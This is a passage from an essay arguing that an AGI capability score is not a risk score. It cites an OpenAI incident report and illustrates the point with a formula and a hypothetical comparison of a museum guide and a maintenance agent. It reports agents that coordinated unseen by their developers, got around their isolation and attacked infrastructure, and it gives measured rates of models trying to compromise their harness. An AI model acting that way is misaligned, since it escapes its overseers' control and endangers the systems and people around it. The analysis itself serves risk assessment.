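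The testers had chosen to assess each agent individually. Once the agents began to share their work, an individual score no longer measured what an agent could do alone, and it didn't measure what the group could do either. A tester who reports a score for a single agent therefore has to check that the agent worked alone.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that pooling their work made the agents far more capable than any one of them might have been alone. METR, more cautiously, thinks the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, but warns that this is hard to know without more experiments. The group also wasted effort on conflicts and didn't achieve its main goal in the period METR studied. Nobody ran the same number of agents in true isolation for comparison, so we can't tell from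 the incident how much of the result came from coordination and how much from the enormous amount of computing.

One form of cooperation does look like a new ability. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. An agent can't learn from an experiment that ends its run, and isolated copies couldn't have passed on what they found. This behavior also fits the theorem in PACE, since each experiment gave one agent evidence that the others lacked.

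The incident partially supports the idea of distributed AGI. The agents divided their labour although nobody had designed them as a group, and OpenAI was slow to recognise this. One team had seen agents communicating in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. But one model was responsible for most of the attack, and the agents were all working on similar security tasks, so the incident doesn't show that a network of narrow agents can become generally intelligent.

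It also shows how much a model can differ from a product. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model was a research prototype that the company didn't intend to release, and the tests lacked many of the safeguards in customers' products. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the infrastructure around it, and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's production harness and standing instructions. This is the company's own measurement, but it supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the behaviour changed a great deal without any change to the weights.

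A low rate can still produce many incidents if enough people use the product. If a system runs N times, attempts something harmful in a fraction p of its runs, and has safeguards that stop a fraction s of the attempts, the expected number of incidents is

N × p × (1 − s)

As a hypothetical example, if the rate fell from 1% in testing to 0.01% in the product, and no further safeguard stopped an attempt, 10,000 test runs would produce 100 incidents and 10 million product runs would produce 1,000.

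### Why an AGI Score is not a risk score

The AGI Score doesn't measure permissions, safeguards or the number of users, and it gives each of its ten domains equal weight whether or not it matters for a particular danger. Hendrycks and colleagues don't present the score as a measure of risk. They list several types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including *pandemic AI*, which could create a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and *cyberwarfare AI*, which could carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. A third type, *self-sustaining AI*, could operate indefinitely without help, acquire resources and defend its own existence.

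Two invented products show how far a score and a risk can diverge.

| | Museum guide | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Score | 95% | 45% |
| Permissions | Display answers on one screen | Run any command on a power company's network |
| Tools | None | Terminal, notes and staff passwords |
| Safeguards | No network connection | None |
| A serious mistake | A visitor learns the wrong date for a vase | A city loses power |

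The maintenance agent handles only text. Under the AGI Score, it loses all 20 points for seeing and hearing, and the eight working-memory points that involve sounds, images or combinations. With fixed weights it also loses the ten storage points, so it can't score above 62%. These limits wouldn't stop it from running a harmful command, since commands are text and it can keep notes. It doesn't need to be good at cyberattacks, because it already has the passwords. It could cause a blackout if it got confused or if a criminal took control of it.

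The museum guide is much more capable but can do very little. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes an even more restricted system, whose only outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog", and argues that it doesn't matter how clever the model behind it is. That is right for a system that only labels photographs of food, but a system with two outputs could do a lot of damage if they opened and closed the gates of a dam.

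The restriction also has to work. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated too, and a more capable model is more likely to find a way around its limits. A high AGI Score is therefore some reason to check the limits carefully, even though it doesn't measure what the product is allowed to do. The museum could also remove the limits itself, for example by connecting the guide to its email and payment systems. That would make the guide much riskier in an afternoon without changing its AGI Score of 95%.
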